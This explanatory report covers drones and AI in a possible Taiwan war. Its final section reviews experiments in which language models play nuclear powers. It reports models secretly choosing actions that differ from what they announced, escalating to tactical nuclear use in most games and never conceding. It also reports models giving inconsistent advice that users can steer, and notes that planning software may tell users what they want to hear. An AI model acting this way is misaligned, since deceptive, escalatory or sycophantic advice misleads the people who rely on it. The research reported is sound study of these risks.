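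Taiwan is far from having enough drones. Its industry can make an estimated 8,000 to 10,000 small ones a year, compared with a government goal of 180,000 a year by 2028 and Ukrainian production of about 200,000 a month. *China & Taiwan Update, August 28, 2026* (Ha, 2026) reports that in August Taiwan's legislature approved NT$240 billion (US$7.3 billion) for unmanned systems over six years, or about $1.2 billion a year. The six-year total is less than half of the $16 billion that Pettyjohn and Campbell give for Taiwan's eight new submarines. American supplies may arrive slowly, since the backlog of military aid to Taiwan is about $32 billion, according to CSIS.

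The plan would also require Taiwan to give its weapons considerable autonomy. Chinese jamming would cut many radio links, so drone boats would search a designated area and attack ships they found there without an operator's approval. Pettyjohn and Campbell accept that weapons in the outer zone would attack any ship they encountered. This would endanger ferries and neutral freighters there, so Taiwan would have to warn ships away without revealing too much about its defences.

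China has drones for the landing force too. On 1 August 2026, state television showed a beach assault in which soldiers used small piloted drones and four-legged robots. Some of the robots carried rifles or grenade launchers and went ahead of the infantry to clear positions, according to the Institute for the Study of War, an American research group. The institute's analysts thought the machines belonged to small units within the attacking force, which otherwise used traditional tactics. Many armoured vehicles bunched together on the beach, a formation that has proved disastrous under drone attack in Ukraine.

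An exercise filmed for television may not represent the PLA's actual plan. If it does, the PLA has added drones to its old way of landing troops without working out how to survive enemy drones. It has begun work on part of this problem, as Lee and Bondar found Chinese frigates near Taiwan practising against unmanned boats.

Chinese officials have mocked the American version of Hellscape, and a defence ministry spokesman said its advocates "should prepare to burn in hell". Chinese military specialists seem to take it more seriously. According to a study presented by Erickson (2026), the Chinese authorities may find the idea worrying but doubt that the United States could carry it out.

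### Would AI make a war more likely?

One way AI could make a war over Taiwan more likely is by making leaders overconfident. If Chinese leaders believe they have a 70% chance of winning and their opponents believe the same about themselves, at least one side is badly wrong. Better intelligence should bring their estimates closer to agreement. But planning software that was trained on optimistic exercises, or that tends to produce the answers its users want, could widen the disagreement by giving each side precise-looking reasons to expect a quick victory.

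Leaders might also have less time to think. James Johnson, cited in Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), argued that AI could destabilise nuclear deterrence by speeding up decisions and making the reasons for them harder to understand. A missile flying at 900 km/h already crosses the Taiwan Strait in just over 11 minutes. AI could help China prepare a large attack with fewer visible signs, or encourage a commander to fire before losing the chance.

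Leaders could misread a machine's behaviour as well. If a drone loses its radio link and crosses into Taiwan's airspace, Taiwan cannot easily tell whether someone ordered it there. China could say the drone had malfunctioned, but a government planning a surprise attack would say the same.

Leaders can also find it easier to hold back when they lose a machine rather than a person. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He wrote that killing an estimated 150 people would have been out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This one case doesn't show that leaders will always hold back, and they may take more risks with drones because no pilot can die.

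The argument for deterrence is mainly that a landing would be difficult. Troopships are large, slow and hard to hide, and a country defending its own coast can use cheaper drones than one sending them across the sea. If both sides improve equally at finding and hitting ships, the change probably hurts the invader more. Chinese leaders who understand this have more reason to wait, provided Taiwan has the weapons and its crews know how to use them.

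AI may also matter less than the reasons for a war. A Taiwanese declaration of independence, a crisis within the Chinese leadership or doubts about American support could outweigh any change in drone technology. Swift warned that people often credit deterrence for keeping the peace without studying why war did not happen. He also thought the focus on 2027 had distracted people from the danger in other years.

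On balance, the argument that drones deter war is stronger for a landing, because they threaten the ships China would need. The argument that they risk escalation is more convincing for a blockade or a confrontation at sea, where China could begin with limited force and both sides would have many machines close together. Drones could therefore discourage an invasion and still increase the number of dangerous incidents.

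### Language models as leaders in a crisis

Researchers have tested how language models behave in the role of national leaders or their advisers. In Payne's experiment, three models played rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from what they had announced. Their options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. To simulate accidents, the program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more violent one and told only the side whose action it had changed.

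In 95% of the games, both sides at least signalled with nuclear weapons, for example by raising alert levels. They used the weapons less often.

| Model | Signalled with nuclear weapons | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 14% |

The percentages are based on 14 appearances by each model, counting both sides when a model played itself, so the 14% for GPT-5.2 represents two cases. In both, the simulated accident turned a less extreme choice into all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once. No model chose any of the eight options for making concessions, even when it was losing.

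Deadlines seemed to have a large effect. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline. But the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario.

Jensen and colleagues tested models with single questions instead of long games. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and the researchers varied which country the model was advising. Eight models answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for the Chinese model ERNIE to 23% for GLM, also Chinese. No model recommended using them in more than 2% of its answers.

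Part of the gap between the two experiments comes from counting nuclear use per game rather than per turn. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each turn would use them in about 28% of games of that length. The rates of 64% to 86% are much higher, so the format must also have made a difference. A hostile opponent, a conflict that builds over many turns and a contest that someone has to win could all encourage escalation.

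Results also varied with the country the model represented. Jensen and colleagues found that the model made nuclear recommendations in 31% of its answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. In an earlier benchmark reviewed in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025), models were especially aggressive when they played the United States. The two tests used different models and options, so it is too early to say that AI generally favours one country.

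Fewer studies compare language models with people. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same four simulations that MBA students had played, including one about the United States, China and Taiwan. The models chose the same action as the students between 25% and 54% of the time in the first round, and between 16% and 33% in the second. Both students and models chose harsher actions as the simulations went on, although the models mostly explained their choices in terms of stability and cooperation.

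Students don't have the experience of generals, and a model can agree with them without making a wise decision. An earlier study that Payne cites compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found the models significantly more aggressive. Experts are a more relevant comparison than students, but they also knew that nobody would die in the simulation.

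None of these experiments can show what a Chinese or American commander would do. A commander has superiors, colleagues, a career and a family, and can ask for more information or refuse to choose from a list. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) explicitly does not claim that models directly mirror human leaders or states. The experiments also used public models with English instructions, while an army might use a different model, retrain it or add its own documents.

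These tests are more useful as a warning about relying on AI models for advice. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers to the same escalation question agreed only 43% of the time. DeepSeek, whose models appear in PLA tenders, was the least consistent. For 42% of the questions, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some answers but not in others. It also recommended such action more often, by eight percentage points, when the question stressed a threat to the country's survival and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike. An officer who already favoured a nuclear threat could repeat the question, or describe the crisis as more severe, until the software recommended one.
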